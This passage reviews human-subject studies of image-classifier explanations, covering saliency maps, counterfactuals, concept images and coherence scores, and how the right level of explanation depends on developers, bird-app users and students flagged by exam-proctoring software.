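Sixt and colleagues asked people which attributes a classifier relied on. They generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky's legs are closer to the middle of its body and Stretchy's are further out. In the training pictures, Stretchies also tended to have rounder blocks, and Stretchies with ambiguous leg positions were more likely to be red. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class. Because the animals were invented,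 participants had no prior knowledge to confuse with what the classifier had learned.

The researchers then measured which attributes the trained classifier used by changing one at a time. Its label changed for 41.7% of the images when they moved the legs, 7.1% when they changed the animal's colour and 3.9% when they changed the blocks' shape. Participants had to mark each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. The relevant ones were legs, colour and shape. Of the 240 people who completed the study, Sixt and colleagues kept the 192 whose written answers showed they had understood the task.

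Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation. The baseline group saw a grid of 50 ordinary images in five columns, ordered from confident Peeky predictions, through uncertain ones, to confident Stretchy predictions. The counterfactual group saw rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changed until the classifier gave it the other label. The concept group saw example images for five automatically discovered concepts, with the relevant regions highlighted.

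| Attribute | Grid of images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Blocks' shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| **All** | **80.8%** | **84.5%** | **32.2%** |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. In the concept group, 81% wrongly thought the background mattered, while fewer than half thought the legs did. Their comments partly explain this. One participant expected only the legs to be highlighted if they were relevant, but found that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Another pointed out that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation mattered.

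These concepts had no names and correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (0.21 to 0.34). The experiment is therefore strong evidence against showing people weak concepts as highlighted regions. It provides little evidence about explanations such as "red animals are more likely to be labelled Stretchy", which would have directly answered one of the questions.

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. They helped people notice the animal's legs and colour, but made them worse at ruling out the background. The background's colour shifted slightly along the rows, about a tenth as much as the animal's, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned the shift decided that the background was relevant.

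The grid had a weakness too, because many participants expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, so they concluded from a few blue Stretchies that colour was irrelevant. Those who thought in terms of "more likely" did better. Any explanation based on examples has this difficulty, because the reader must work out both the attribute and how reliable it is.

The scoring is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Bending the animal changed the label for 3.6% of the images, almost as often as changing the blocks' shape did. Sixt and colleagues treated posture as irrelevant because its effects went in no consistent direction, but someone who takes "relevant" to mean "able to change the label" could reasonably count posture as relevant.

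### An ideal saliency map

A poor result with saliency maps could come from the method that computes them. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) addressed this by including an artificial "oracle" map, designed to reveal the right answers through simple patterns of highlighting. If even this map doesn't help, better attribution methods may not be enough.

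Participants had experience with machine learning and did one of two tasks. In the first, they compared two classifiers meant to detect buses and trains. One had learned from correctly labelled photographs. The other had learned from photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains, so in effect it detected cars. After seeing 32 examples, participants chose which classifier a company should deploy at a station under different priorities, and which was more likely to be right about each of 12 images. In the second task, they saw a photograph, the classifier's decision on it and a copy with a large blurred area, and predicted whether the blur would change the decision.

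| Maps | Choosing a classifier | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that maps don't help, because judging from the percentages, each condition had only about six people, and the margins of error are around ten percentage points. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed very small improvements, but they could also have missed fairly large ones. The drop to 48.9% among people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout the first task came closest to significance.

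The oracle result is still surprising, since people who read the pattern correctly could have answered most questions from the map alone. Participants interpreted the maps in widely varying ways. Those who had maps only for the examples often compared a new image with similar ones they had seen. Those who had maps throughout tended to read each map on its own, which makes it harder to notice a pattern across many images.

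Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the classifiers more accurately, but this was true of only one task. In the first task, 42% of those who saw the oracle map mentioned that one classifier reacted to cars, compared with 17% of those who saw no map and 13% of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the second, the simplest pattern was that blurring never turned a "no bus or train" into a "yes". People without maps described it most often (83%, compared with 33% with the oracle map and 13% with the other maps). Some people with Grad-CAM instead proposed theories about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour. A heatmap can draw people's attention to details of single images when the useful rule is about the labels.

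### Written reasons and wrong labels

People often need to decide whether to accept a particular label, rather than predict the classifier in general. Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* Participants identified dog breeds in photographs with the help of an AI system's label, which was sometimes wrong, and either a Grad-CAM map alone or a map with an explanation written by GPT-4o. Every participant saw both kinds of explanation.

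The written explanations made people more confident, especially when the label was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. They also made people more likely to accept wrong labels. When right and wrong labels are equally common, an explanation that increases acceptance of both improves accuracy only if it increases acceptance of right labels more.

Text from a separate language model is unlikely to report the classifier's reasons reliably, because it may only justify the decision. The experiment's results therefore apply to fluent text added to a map, and a written explanation that reported those reasons accurately could have a different effect.

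*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) describes a large experiment on classification decisions more generally, in which the persuasiveness of a language model's explanations made no meaningful difference to people's accuracy. This fits the dog-breed result that an explanation can change how sure people feel without changing how often they are right.

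A classifier's confidence score is sometimes more useful to people than an explanation. It gives no reason for a label, but people can use it to decide when to doubt one. In an earlier experiment, people tried to label dog photographs that had been altered to mislead a classifier and were also very hard for people. Seeing only the classifier's confidence helped them more than any of the explanations, including saliency maps and similar photographs from the training set. In another test in the same research, similar photographs helped 11 AI experts significantly more than Grad-CAM did.

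### Between coarse and fine

Some direct evidence supports a middle level. In crowdsourced experiments published in 2021, people estimated a model's predictions better when the explanations balanced coarse and fine features. Coarse features are easier to understand, while fine ones can distinguish cases that look the same at a coarser level.

The result supports choosing features of moderate detail. But the coarse and fine features may differ only as whole and part, like the ambulance and its flash light, so the result doesn't show how specific an explanation should be on the scale from "scarlet" to "red" to "coloured". Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that people missed more of the concepts in a picture as the list of concepts grew longer, so an explanation with many fine features can lose its advantage because people fail to spot them.

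### Why the results disagree

How useful a heatmap is depends largely on whether a cue's location reveals what the cue is. In the husky pictures, the snow is separate from the dog, so a heatmap over the background nearly identifies the cue. A Peeky's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no highlighted region can separate them. Heatmaps could therefore succeed with huskies and fail with Peekies even if they were equally faithful for both. An auditor who suspects a background cue has more reason to start with a heatmap than one who suspects a colour or a texture.

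The comparison group matters just as much. Colin and colleagues showed people without explanations five labelled images before each test. Sixt and colleagues gave their comparison group 50 images sorted by the classifier's confidence, which is itself a good explanation and much harder to improve on. An explanation that helps more than five labelled images might add nothing for an engineer who can look through thousands of the classifier's decisions.

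Utility scores can also be misleading, because their upper limit depends on the baseline. People predicted the otter classifier correctly 89.0% of the time without help, so even perfect accuracy would give a utility of 100 / 89.0 = 1.12. In the original husky task, the limit was 100 / 61.6 = 1.62. A score of 1.10 is therefore close to the maximum for otters but far below it for huskies.

The experiments also used "concept" to mean different things. Fel and colleagues showed image patches with heatmaps, Geng and colleagues showed boxes, and Sixt and colleagues showed highlighted regions that had little connection with the output. None told participants in words that the classifier relied on snow or on the animal's colour. A more direct comparison would give separate groups a heatmap, concept images or a short written rule for the same classifier, check that each explanation is faithful, and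 measure how well each group predicts the classifier's labels for new images.

Some recent studies compare several kinds of explanation but were not designed to test which kind best helps people predict or check a classifier. *SketchXplain* (2026) compares saliency maps, highlighted photographs, outline drawings and sketches of skin lesions. Ten people without clinical training thought aloud while using them to look for warning signs of melanoma. This method can reveal misunderstandings, but the sample is too small to rank the formats. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studies 24 people using heatmap, concept and example-based explanations of bird labels, and reports their experience rather than their accuracy.

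## Do people notice when an AI's concepts are too specific?

When an explanation presents a concept as a set of images, the reader has to work out what the images have in common. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of someone walking on a railway line "dangerous", and the explanation consists of five other photographs that produced similar activations. If the five show people on railway lines in different places, the classifier has probably learned something like "person on the tracks". If all five also show the same signal box, the concept may be "person on the tracks beside that signal box". This narrower concept is a worse basis for judging danger, because the classifier could miss a person on any other stretch of line.

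How much a reader can infer from the repetition depends on the rest of the dataset. If the activations are unrelated to the signal box and a tenth of the photographs show it, all five concept images will show it in about one set in 100,000. If nine-tenths of the photographs show it, this will happen in 59% of sets, so the repetition means little. The signal box might also appear every time only because the photographer took all the pictures of trespassers in one place. Still, a careful reader should be suspicious when an irrelevant detail repeats, and somewhat reassured when it varies. Two experiments at Dresden University of Technology tested whether people react this way.

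### Generalising over the action

In the first, Müller asked 33 people to evaluate a fictitious AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. Müller made up the AI's decisions and assembled its concept images by hand, to control exactly how they matched each scene. For each of 60 scenes, participants said whether the decision was correct, looked at five concept images, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. They then named the concept and explained their rating.

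| Concept images | Example for a person walking on the tracks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside and away from the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, with no tracks | 31.9 |

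Müller expected generalisations to score as well as precise images and higher than the other three kinds, since they suggest that the AI has grasped what makes the scene dangerous. People did rate them higher than the wrong relations and the irrelevant images, but significantly lower than precise images and no differently from images that all showed the same wrong action.

People's preference for precise images depended on whether they agreed with the AI's decision. When they agreed that a scene was dangerous, they rated precise images 90.8 and generalisations 78.5. When they disagreed, their ratings for precise images, generalisations and wrong actions did not differ reliably. Ratings of how well an AI has done its job therefore partly reflect whether people agree with its answer.

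Participants may not have noticed that the actions varied. Their names for the generalisations mentioned the person's position relative to the tracks 94% of the time, but an action only 37% of the time. Many names were close to "person on tracks", the general concept Müller had in mind, but people may have arrived at it by ignoring the actions. Müller argues against this because participants complained about sets whose images were too different from each other. However, such comments appeared in only 4.2% of the explanations, too few to show much about what most people noticed, and nobody complained that a concept was too precise.

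Participants may also have thought the AI's job was to find similar pictures, which would make the closest match the best. Or they may like some generality but have found enough of it in the precise images, which still showed different people in different clothes and places. The result also resembles the preference for detail that Bechlivanidis and colleagues found in everyday explanations.

The participants may not have been wrong, though. Someone sitting on the tracks may take longer to get out of the way than someone walking across them, so a classifier that ignores the action could lose useful information. The generalisations also didn't always vary the action. Some varied the reason a person couldn't see the train. A better test would use a detail unrelated to danger.

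### Repeating the background

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, used the background of the scene as that detail. All their photographs came from a railway testing facility, so the backgrounds differed only superficially. The other three features were relevant to danger: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they were facing, and their action.

Each feature matched the classified scene in either all five concept images or only two or three of them. Müller and Klausing combined the four features in every possible way, which let them separate the effect of each feature. Fifty-nine people each rated a simulated AI in 128 trials, again from 0 to 100.

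| Feature | Same | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

People sensibly wanted the relevant features to stay the same, most of all the distance. A careful reader would have given higher ratings when the background varied, but people rated repeated backgrounds slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 points in favour of varied backgrounds to about 3.1 points in favour of repeated ones, which leaves little room for a real preference for varied backgrounds.

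Most participants rated same and varied backgrounds similarly, so the average isn't the result of two large groups with opposite preferences cancelling out. The two ratings differed by less than five points for 40 participants. Another 14 preferred the same background by at least five points, and five preferred varied backgrounds by at least that much. If the two preferences were equally common, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so there is only weak evidence that more people prefer the same background than prefer varied ones.

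An instruction video had also warned participants that concept images can be too similar as well as too different. It used the example of recognising a dog, and explained that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images. But the video did not tell participants to pay attention to the backgrounds of railway scenes, and they may not have applied a lesson about dogs to a different task.

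Müller and Klausing distinguish two faults that a repeated background could reveal. An overfitted classifier uses irrelevant details as well as relevant ones, so the background would repeat along with everything else. A classifier that has learned a shortcut uses irrelevant details instead of relevant ones, so the background would repeat while the relevant features vary. Participants were indifferent to the background when all three relevant features were the same. When the distance varied, they rated repeated backgrounds higher, and Müller and Klausing conclude that people even encourage shortcut learning.

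That conclusion goes further than the data. In the detailed comparisons, the preference for repeated backgrounds was significant in only two combinations, and the action also stayed the same in both. When distance, direction and action varied and only the background repeated, which is the clearest sign of a shortcut, people showed no significant preference. It is safer to conclude that people failed to penalise shortcuts than that they rewarded them.

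### Noticing a detail and objecting to it

The ratings don't show whether participants overlooked the repeated backgrounds or saw them and didn't mind. Nobody asked them whether the AI was using the background. Sixt and colleagues did ask this about their invented animals, and most people who saw concept images wrongly suspected that the AI was using the background.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants replaced a hard question, whether the AI relied on the background, with an easier one, whether the background was dangerous. They may have ignored the background because it wasn't. An earlier experiment by Müller supports this. Participants knew that an AI system only had to detect people and could not assess danger, but they still gave it lower ratings when the people it missed were in danger.

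Another possibility is that people read the concept images as they would an explanation from a person. To explain the difference between facing the tracks and facing away, a teacher might use two pictures with the same background, so that nothing else distracts the pupil. People who read the concept images this way would see the shared background as helpful. Müller and Klausing call this idea highly speculative, and their experiment didn't test it.

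Participants may also have thought the shared background was harmless. Several photographs from one testing facility could look like they were taken on the same afternoon, and participants never saw the AI fail at another location. Someone who had just watched it miss a child at an unfamiliar crossing might react very differently to five pictures of the same place, so the experiment could underestimate how critical people would be of a real system.

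The handmade sets could overestimate how well people notice overly specific concepts, because they repeated a background exactly, which makes the repetition easy to see. Images from a real classifier might share only sunny weather or a rural setting, and a reader could look at them for a long time without noticing. Both experiments used one subject, railway danger, and novices from one university's participant pool. Each person gave many ratings, so the averages are fairly precise for these groups, but they may not hold for other people or other kinds of image.

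### Coherence as a measure of quality

Researchers often judge a set of concept images by its coherence, or how clearly the images show the same thing. In one common test, which Fel and colleagues used with CRAFT, people look for an image that doesn't belong. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023), 30 participants found that image 88% of the time. Such a test can reveal that a concept's images are unrelated, but not that the concept is too narrow. If four images show people beside the same signal box and the fifth shows someone elsewhere, participants can easily pick out the fifth, so the narrow concept gets a perfect score.

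Automatic measures can also fail to detect that a concept is too specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) scores single units of a network by the average similarity between images that activate them, giving more weight to images that activate them strongly. A unit that responds to both mobile phones and rulers gets a low score. A unit that responds to close-up photographs of a koala scores about 0.9, which is near the top. To check the score, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images and asked which focused more on a single concept. People agreed with the score 79% of the time overall and 93.5% of the time when the two sets' scores were very far apart.

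The agreement shows that the score measures the similarity people see, but not that more similarity is better. Suppose one unit responds to people on any railway line, and its images have an average similarity of 0.5. Another responds only to people at one crossing, and its images have an average similarity of 0.9. The score ranks the second unit higher, although the first would be more useful for recognising danger.

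The measure may even encourage narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a new set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. When they created 64 times as many features as the layer had units, the highest score reached 1.00 at every layer they tested, meaning that the images that activated the top-scoring feature were practically identical by this measure. Such a feature may respond to little more than one picture.

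Coherence is still useful, because readers can't name a concept if its images have nothing in common. A very low score is therefore a defect, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. Choosing more varied pictures isn't a remedy either. If the classifier relies on the signal box, varied pictures would only hide the fault.

Ratings of coherence therefore need a second check, of whether the images vary in irrelevant details. One could compare how often each such detail appears in the concept images and in the whole dataset, as in the signal box calculation. As with TCAV, someone would have to list the details beforehand.

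### Biases that people do detect

People are better at recognising a bias when the explanation isolates it and they know what to look for. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. For each explanation method, 25 people saw explanations of decisions on images with the border and answered whether the border had affected the prediction.

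Concept relevance propagation traces a label's score back through one learned feature at a time. It gives each feature a heatmap and example images in which the feature contributed strongly to a decision. People who saw these explanations recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, both were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet people rated concept relevance propagation lowest for clarity, and those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident.

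Crowd workers for *Salient ImageNet* (2021) didn't know what they were looking for, but the question they were asked made their task easier than the railway participants'. For each of 1,160 features, they saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps, and said whether the highlighted area was on the main object, on separate objects or in the background. They didn't have to decide whether a classifier should use the background. The majority placed 160 features outside the main object, and the researchers classified these as spurious. The railway participants had to notice the repetition, infer that the AI relied on it and then count that against the AI, without a heatmap on the background.

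A warning seems to help most when it is specific. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of them knew about the misleading signals it might have learned, such as a text tag. Without explanations, the median recommendation for biased classifiers was 4. Among people who didn't know about the signals, it was 3 with every kind of explanation, which shows more doubt but not clear rejection. Among those who knew, it fell to 2 with TCAV, but only to 3 with the saliency maps.

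Müller and Klausing cite this study as evidence that concept-based explanations help people detect biases. The study supports this claim only when the bias is visible and people already know to look for it. When the misleading signal was a blurred background, TCAV struggled to detect it even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for blur directly.

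## How does the right level depend on the audience?

An explanation that helps one audience may be useless to another. Suppose a university uses an image classifier to flag webcam pictures of exam candidates who seem to be holding phones, and it flags a student who was holding a calculator. The developer wants to know what to fix, the invigilator wants to know whether to believe the flag, and the student wants to know how to contest it.

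Zednik (2019) generalises this observation in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, arguing that a system is opaque only to people who lack the knowledge they need to explain its behaviour for their own purposes. An engineer who can read every weight in a network may still lack that knowledge, while a clerk may need to know very little. To work out what knowledge each person needs, Zednik uses three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr described in 1982. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the hardware this happens. The table applies these levels to the exam classifier.

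| Person | Main question | A suitable answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Technician who runs the software | What does it do? | Which pictures go in and which flags come out |
| Invigilator who acts on a flag | Why? | Something in the scene, such as a dark object in the hand |
| Student | Why? | The same |
| Auditor | Why? | Whether hearing aids, for example, also cause flags |
| Developer | How, and sometimes where? | The network's internal features and the hardware that computes them |

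Marr's levels bear on the choice between pixels and concepts because Zednik holds that an answer to "why" has to refer to things in the world that the person can recognise. A heatmap meets this requirement only if the person can recognise what the highlighted pixels together show. Marr's levels are still distinct from levels of abstraction as defined earlier, since "a dark object in the hand" and "an object in the hand" both answer the student's "why", although the second is more abstract.

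In one example, a heatmap for a handwritten 2 has the shape of a 2, and Zednik concludes that the classifier outputs "2" because the picture shows a 2. The heatmap doesn't establish this, since it could have that shape simply because the picture does, as with the cat's stripes in Guided Grad-CAM. Zednik's argument is also about roles, and experiments are needed to show whether people in those roles benefit from the matching explanations.

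### Developers looking for faults

Developers need to know how the system works inside because they have to change it. Single weights seldom help, because changing one may do nothing noticeable or alter everything. Internal features that match something recognisable are more useful. Zednik cites 2018 work by Bau and colleagues on networks that generate pictures of churches. When they switched off groups of units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Switching off the units behind unwanted textures improved the pictures. These networks generate images instead of classifying them, but a developer could try the same thing on the exam classifier by switching off a feature for dark rectangles and checking whether the false flags stop.

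Developers must find a fault before they can fix it, and pixel-level attributions help because they don't require a list of possible causes in advance. Some are also fast to compute. Bodria and colleagues timed explanation methods on a VGG network and report roughly 0.25 seconds per picture for Grad-CAM and 21 seconds for RISE. At those speeds, 10,000 pictures would take about 42 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than two days with RISE.

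But relying on one method is risky. Bodria and colleagues used several methods to explain the label "puck" for a photograph of an ice hockey player. LIME highlighted the ice, XRAI the player's stick, RISE the player and Grad-CAM the fans in the background. A developer with only the Grad-CAM map might have spent a week collecting hockey photographs without fans. When the researchers tested three concepts with TCAV, they found that ice and hockey players were important for "puck" but cheering fans were not. The fans therefore probably don't matter much for the class as a whole, although they may have affected the label for this photograph.

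It therefore seems sensible for developers to use heatmaps to find suspect features and then use concepts to test them, but there is little direct evidence that developers catch more faults this way. In the experiment by Im and colleagues, the gain from saliency maps for people with machine learning experience was too small to distinguish from chance. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, TCAV helped most when people already knew which misleading signal to look for.

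### What users of a bird app wanted

*Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most detailed sources on people who use a classifier without building it. It reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Their knowledge of birds ranged from none to professional, and their knowledge of AI varied as widely.

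Each person saw three real identifications by the app. One was right, one was a mistake that an experienced birdwatcher might make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. The researchers had no access to Merlin's classifier, so they drew up mock explanations in four forms: heatmaps, similar photographs from the training set, lists of concepts with numerical weights, and "prototypes", which are concept images tied to a place. The prototypes put boxes around parts of the photograph and matched each to a part of a training photograph. Because the explanations were not real, the interviews show what people wanted and liked, but not what would have made people more accurate.

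Participants who knew birds wanted more specific concepts. Four people complained that "long beak" or "white body" was too general, and suggested terms birdwatchers use, such as "rump" and "wingbars". All four had been birding for some years or could identify most local birds, and none of the seven beginners made this complaint. The experts that Tanaka and Taylor studied also named birds more specifically, so an explanation for an expert should probably use the expert's vocabulary.

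Knowledge of birds also helped people read a heatmap, because they had to know a species' distinguishing features to notice when one was missing. When the app labelled a marsh wren as a house wren, one participant who knew a lot about both birds and AI noticed that the heatmap left out areas that separate the two species, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow.

Other participants planned to use the concepts as a checklist, and to distrust the label if the explanation cited red feathers on a bird that had none. This is a good way to catch false statements about the picture, though it doesn't test faithfulness.

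Seven of the app's users said they would use explanations to decide whether to rely on its label, 14 wanted to learn to identify birds without it, and four wanted to know how to take photographs that it would handle better. A heatmap that covers the whole bird serves none of these purposes well. One participant asked whether such a heatmap would make anyone take a different photo. People learning to identify birds presumably need something closer to the visual reasons that raters in Qi and colleagues' study thought best for teaching.

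To decide whether to rely on the app's answer, eight participants asked for its confidence score before they had seen any explanations. One suggested that the app could show when its confidence in the species was low and name only the family, such as "wren". The request for confidence scores is consistent with the experiment on altered dog photographs, in which a confidence score helped people more than any explanation. Two participants also worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong label would mislead people who were trying to learn, and Naiseh and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds suggests that this concern was justified.

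The interviews suggest that Zednik's scheme is harder to apply to Merlin, because one user can fill several roles. The same person uploads the photograph, decides what to believe and may report mistakes to the developers. One participant proposed tapping a badly placed box to tell the developers that it was "not a part of the bird". The right level for one user can therefore change quickly as they move from one task to another.

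### Do pixel maps suit experts and concepts everyone else?

Bodria and colleagues assert that saliency maps are useful only to expert users who want to check how robust a classifier is, and that a general audience needs concepts. Their reason is that people don't think in pixels. They offer no experiment with users to support this, and the reason is weak, because someone looking at a heatmap sees a highlighted bird or patch of snow rather than individual pixels.

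The Merlin interviews allow a rough check because Kim and colleagues list who made each comment. The table groups those comments by how much the participants knew about AI.

| Knowledge of AI | Participants | Called heatmaps too coarse or uninformative | Found concept lists overwhelming or unattractive | Named prototypes as a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium | 8 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
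| High | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The interviews don't support the claim, which implies that complaints about heatmaps should come mainly from people who know little about AI, and complaints about concepts mainly from those who know a lot. Three of the five AI experts found the heatmaps too coarse, and three of the four people who disliked the concept lists knew little about AI. These numbers are far too small to establish the opposite claim, and they count only the people who happened to raise a point in an interview.

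People who disliked the concept lists objected mainly to the numbers. One said, "I sort of tune out with numbers after a while." Another person with little knowledge of AI praised the concepts as exactly how people used to learn to identify birds. These comments, along with the popularity of prototypes, which show parts without numbers, suggest that a general audience may like concepts but dislike weighted sums of them.

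Experiments that measured performance don't support the claim either. Grad-CAM maps helped ordinary crowd workers predict the husky classifier's decisions, whereas 11 AI experts did better with similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. The claim would be fairer if it were about knowledge of the subject rather than knowledge of AI, because someone who knows wrens is much more likely to guess which property of a highlighted region mattered.

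### Matching the map to the question

A heatmap can also disappoint viewers because it answers a different question from the one they had in mind. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha and colleagues classify questions by whether they concern a single class or a group of classes, and by whether they name an alternative. Most methods can compute a separate map for each kind of question by explaining a different score.

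| Question | Score that the map explains |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | $f_{\text{husky}}$ |
| Why dog? | Sum of $f_c$ over all dogs |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | $f_{\text{husky}} - f_{\text{shih-tzu}}$ |
| Why husky and not another dog? | $f_{\text{husky}}$ minus the sum of $f_c$ over the other dogs |
| Why dog and not cat? | Sum over dogs minus sum over cats |

With Grad-CAM, the map for "why husky and not shih-tzu?" is the husky map minus the shih-tzu map, as long as both maps keep their negative totals. Suppose the eyes have a value of 1.8 for "husky" and 0.3 for "shih-tzu", while the nose has 1.2 for both. The new map gives the eyes 1.5 and the nose 0, because the nose is equally good evidence for either breed.

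This map is more useful than the ordinary one to a dog show visitor who confuses the two breeds, although a beginner may also need the words "blue eyes".

The formula for comparing one class with a whole group has a flaw if the scores are the network's raw outputs. Suppose a wheel adds 1 to the score of every class in the group of ten kinds of car. The wheel's value in the map for "why sports car and not other cars?" is $1 - 9 = -8$, so it looks like strong evidence against a sports car, although it doesn't favour any kind of car over another. Subtracting the average of the other nine scores, instead of their sum, would give zero.

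Elisha and colleagues tested the maps by blacking out the highlighted pixels and measuring how the relevant probabilities changed. Scores were higher for questions about groups, such as "why car?", than for questions about a single class, and they concluded that groups are easier to explain faithfully. But each kind of question has its own measure with its own range, so the scores don't really support a comparison. They also didn't test the maps on people, so their suggestion that clinicians might prefer broad explanations and patients more detailed ones is a guess. It is interesting because it reverses the usual assumption about experts.

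### Letting the user change the level

If the same person needs different levels at different moments, software could let them switch. *Interactivity x Explainability* examined this with 24 people, six for each combination of high or low knowledge of machine learning and of birds. Everyone tried 12 mock explanations, which were heatmaps, concepts and prototypes in four versions each. The first version was static. The second had a slider that hid the less important parts. The third had overlays that named the nearest bird part when people pointed at a heatmap or prototype, and marked a concept's place in the photograph when they pointed at the concept. The fourth let people edit the bird with six menus, for example by turning a red wing blue, and watch the explanation and label change.

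Participants had about two minutes with each explanation and then named the parts of the bird that it showed as most and least important. Afterwards, they rated and ranked the four versions.

People found it easier to connect the explanation to the photograph with overlays than with any other version, and they preferred overlays to both the static version and the editing menus. Of the 24 participants, 18 spoke well of the overlays. An overlay lets the user make a small change of level on demand, adding a name to a place or a place to a name without changing the rest of the screen.

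The slider had a more mixed reception. Twelve people said that controlling the amount of information made the explanations less overwhelming, and six liked having the parts sorted by importance. Yet in the ratings, participants were more inclined to say there was too much information with the slider than without it, perhaps because the slider was one more thing to understand.

People disagreed most sharply about editing, and often the same person had conflicting views. Twenty people found it useful for understanding how the classifier made decisions in general, and some wanted to try it on other birds. The concept lists used bars instead of numbers, partly because of the complaints in the Merlin interviews, but the static version still confused 16 people. Editing also helped here, as six of them worked out what the list meant by changing the bird and watching the bars.

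However, 12 people found editing overwhelming, including five who knew little about either machine learning or birds. Six menus with two options each give $2^6 = 64$ possible pictures, and 11 people had trouble telling which edit had caused which change. In 61 of the 72 trials, people dealt with this by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying the next.

The researchers recommend building this habit into the software by allowing only one edit at a time. That would make each effect clearer but hide some of the effects that editing is best at revealing. For the goldfinch classifier, either the head or the wing was enough, so single edits would make it seem that neither mattered. With six parts, software could offer the six single edits first and then the 15 pairs, for a total of 21 edited pictures instead of the 63 needed to cover every combination.

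People may also keep editing an explanation until it agrees with what they already believed, a risk the researchers raise but didn't measure. All the participants had an academic or research affiliation, so even those who knew little about machine learning may have been unusually comfortable with charts and menus. Because the explanations were mock-ups, nobody could discover a real fault by exploring them.

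The researchers also advise choosing a good starting view and making the controls optional. Kim and colleagues had sketched something similar for Merlin. The user would first see the photograph with a few boxes on it. Tapping a box would show the matching part of a training photograph and a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing", with the numbers available to those who wanted them. This would let a beginner stop at the boxes while an expert went on to check the wingbars.

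### People affected by a decision

A birdwatcher loses little if the app confuses two wrens, so these preferences are a poor guide to what the flagged student needs. The student needs to know whether the decision rests on a mistake, and whether the university is allowed to use the reason behind it. A heatmap over the calculator would help the student show a mistake, because it identifies the object to produce as evidence. "A dark rectangular object in the hand" would help with both questions, since the student can reply that the rules allow calculators. If the classifier had flagged the student because of a hearing aid, the student would have a different and more serious complaint.

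Zednik interprets the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as possibly entitling people to know which factors led to a decision, such as a low income when a loan is refused, but not how the system represents or calculates them. Legal scholars disagree about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation at all.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more explicit. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including software for detecting cheating in exams. People can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

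The article doesn't require explanations to use either pixels or concepts. A heatmap or a list of concepts alone could hardly satisfy it, because neither shows whether an invigilator looked at the picture before the university cancelled the exam result. The student is also owed an account of what people did with the classifier's output, which no method for explaining classifiers supplies.

Some classifiers may also rely on patterns that everyday words don't describe. Zednik suggests that society could then protect people's rights through others who understand the technical explanation, such as an expert witness in court. The student's expert might need signed gradients or the activations of single units, and would have to explain to the judge what they mean.

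## How does the right level depend on the domain?

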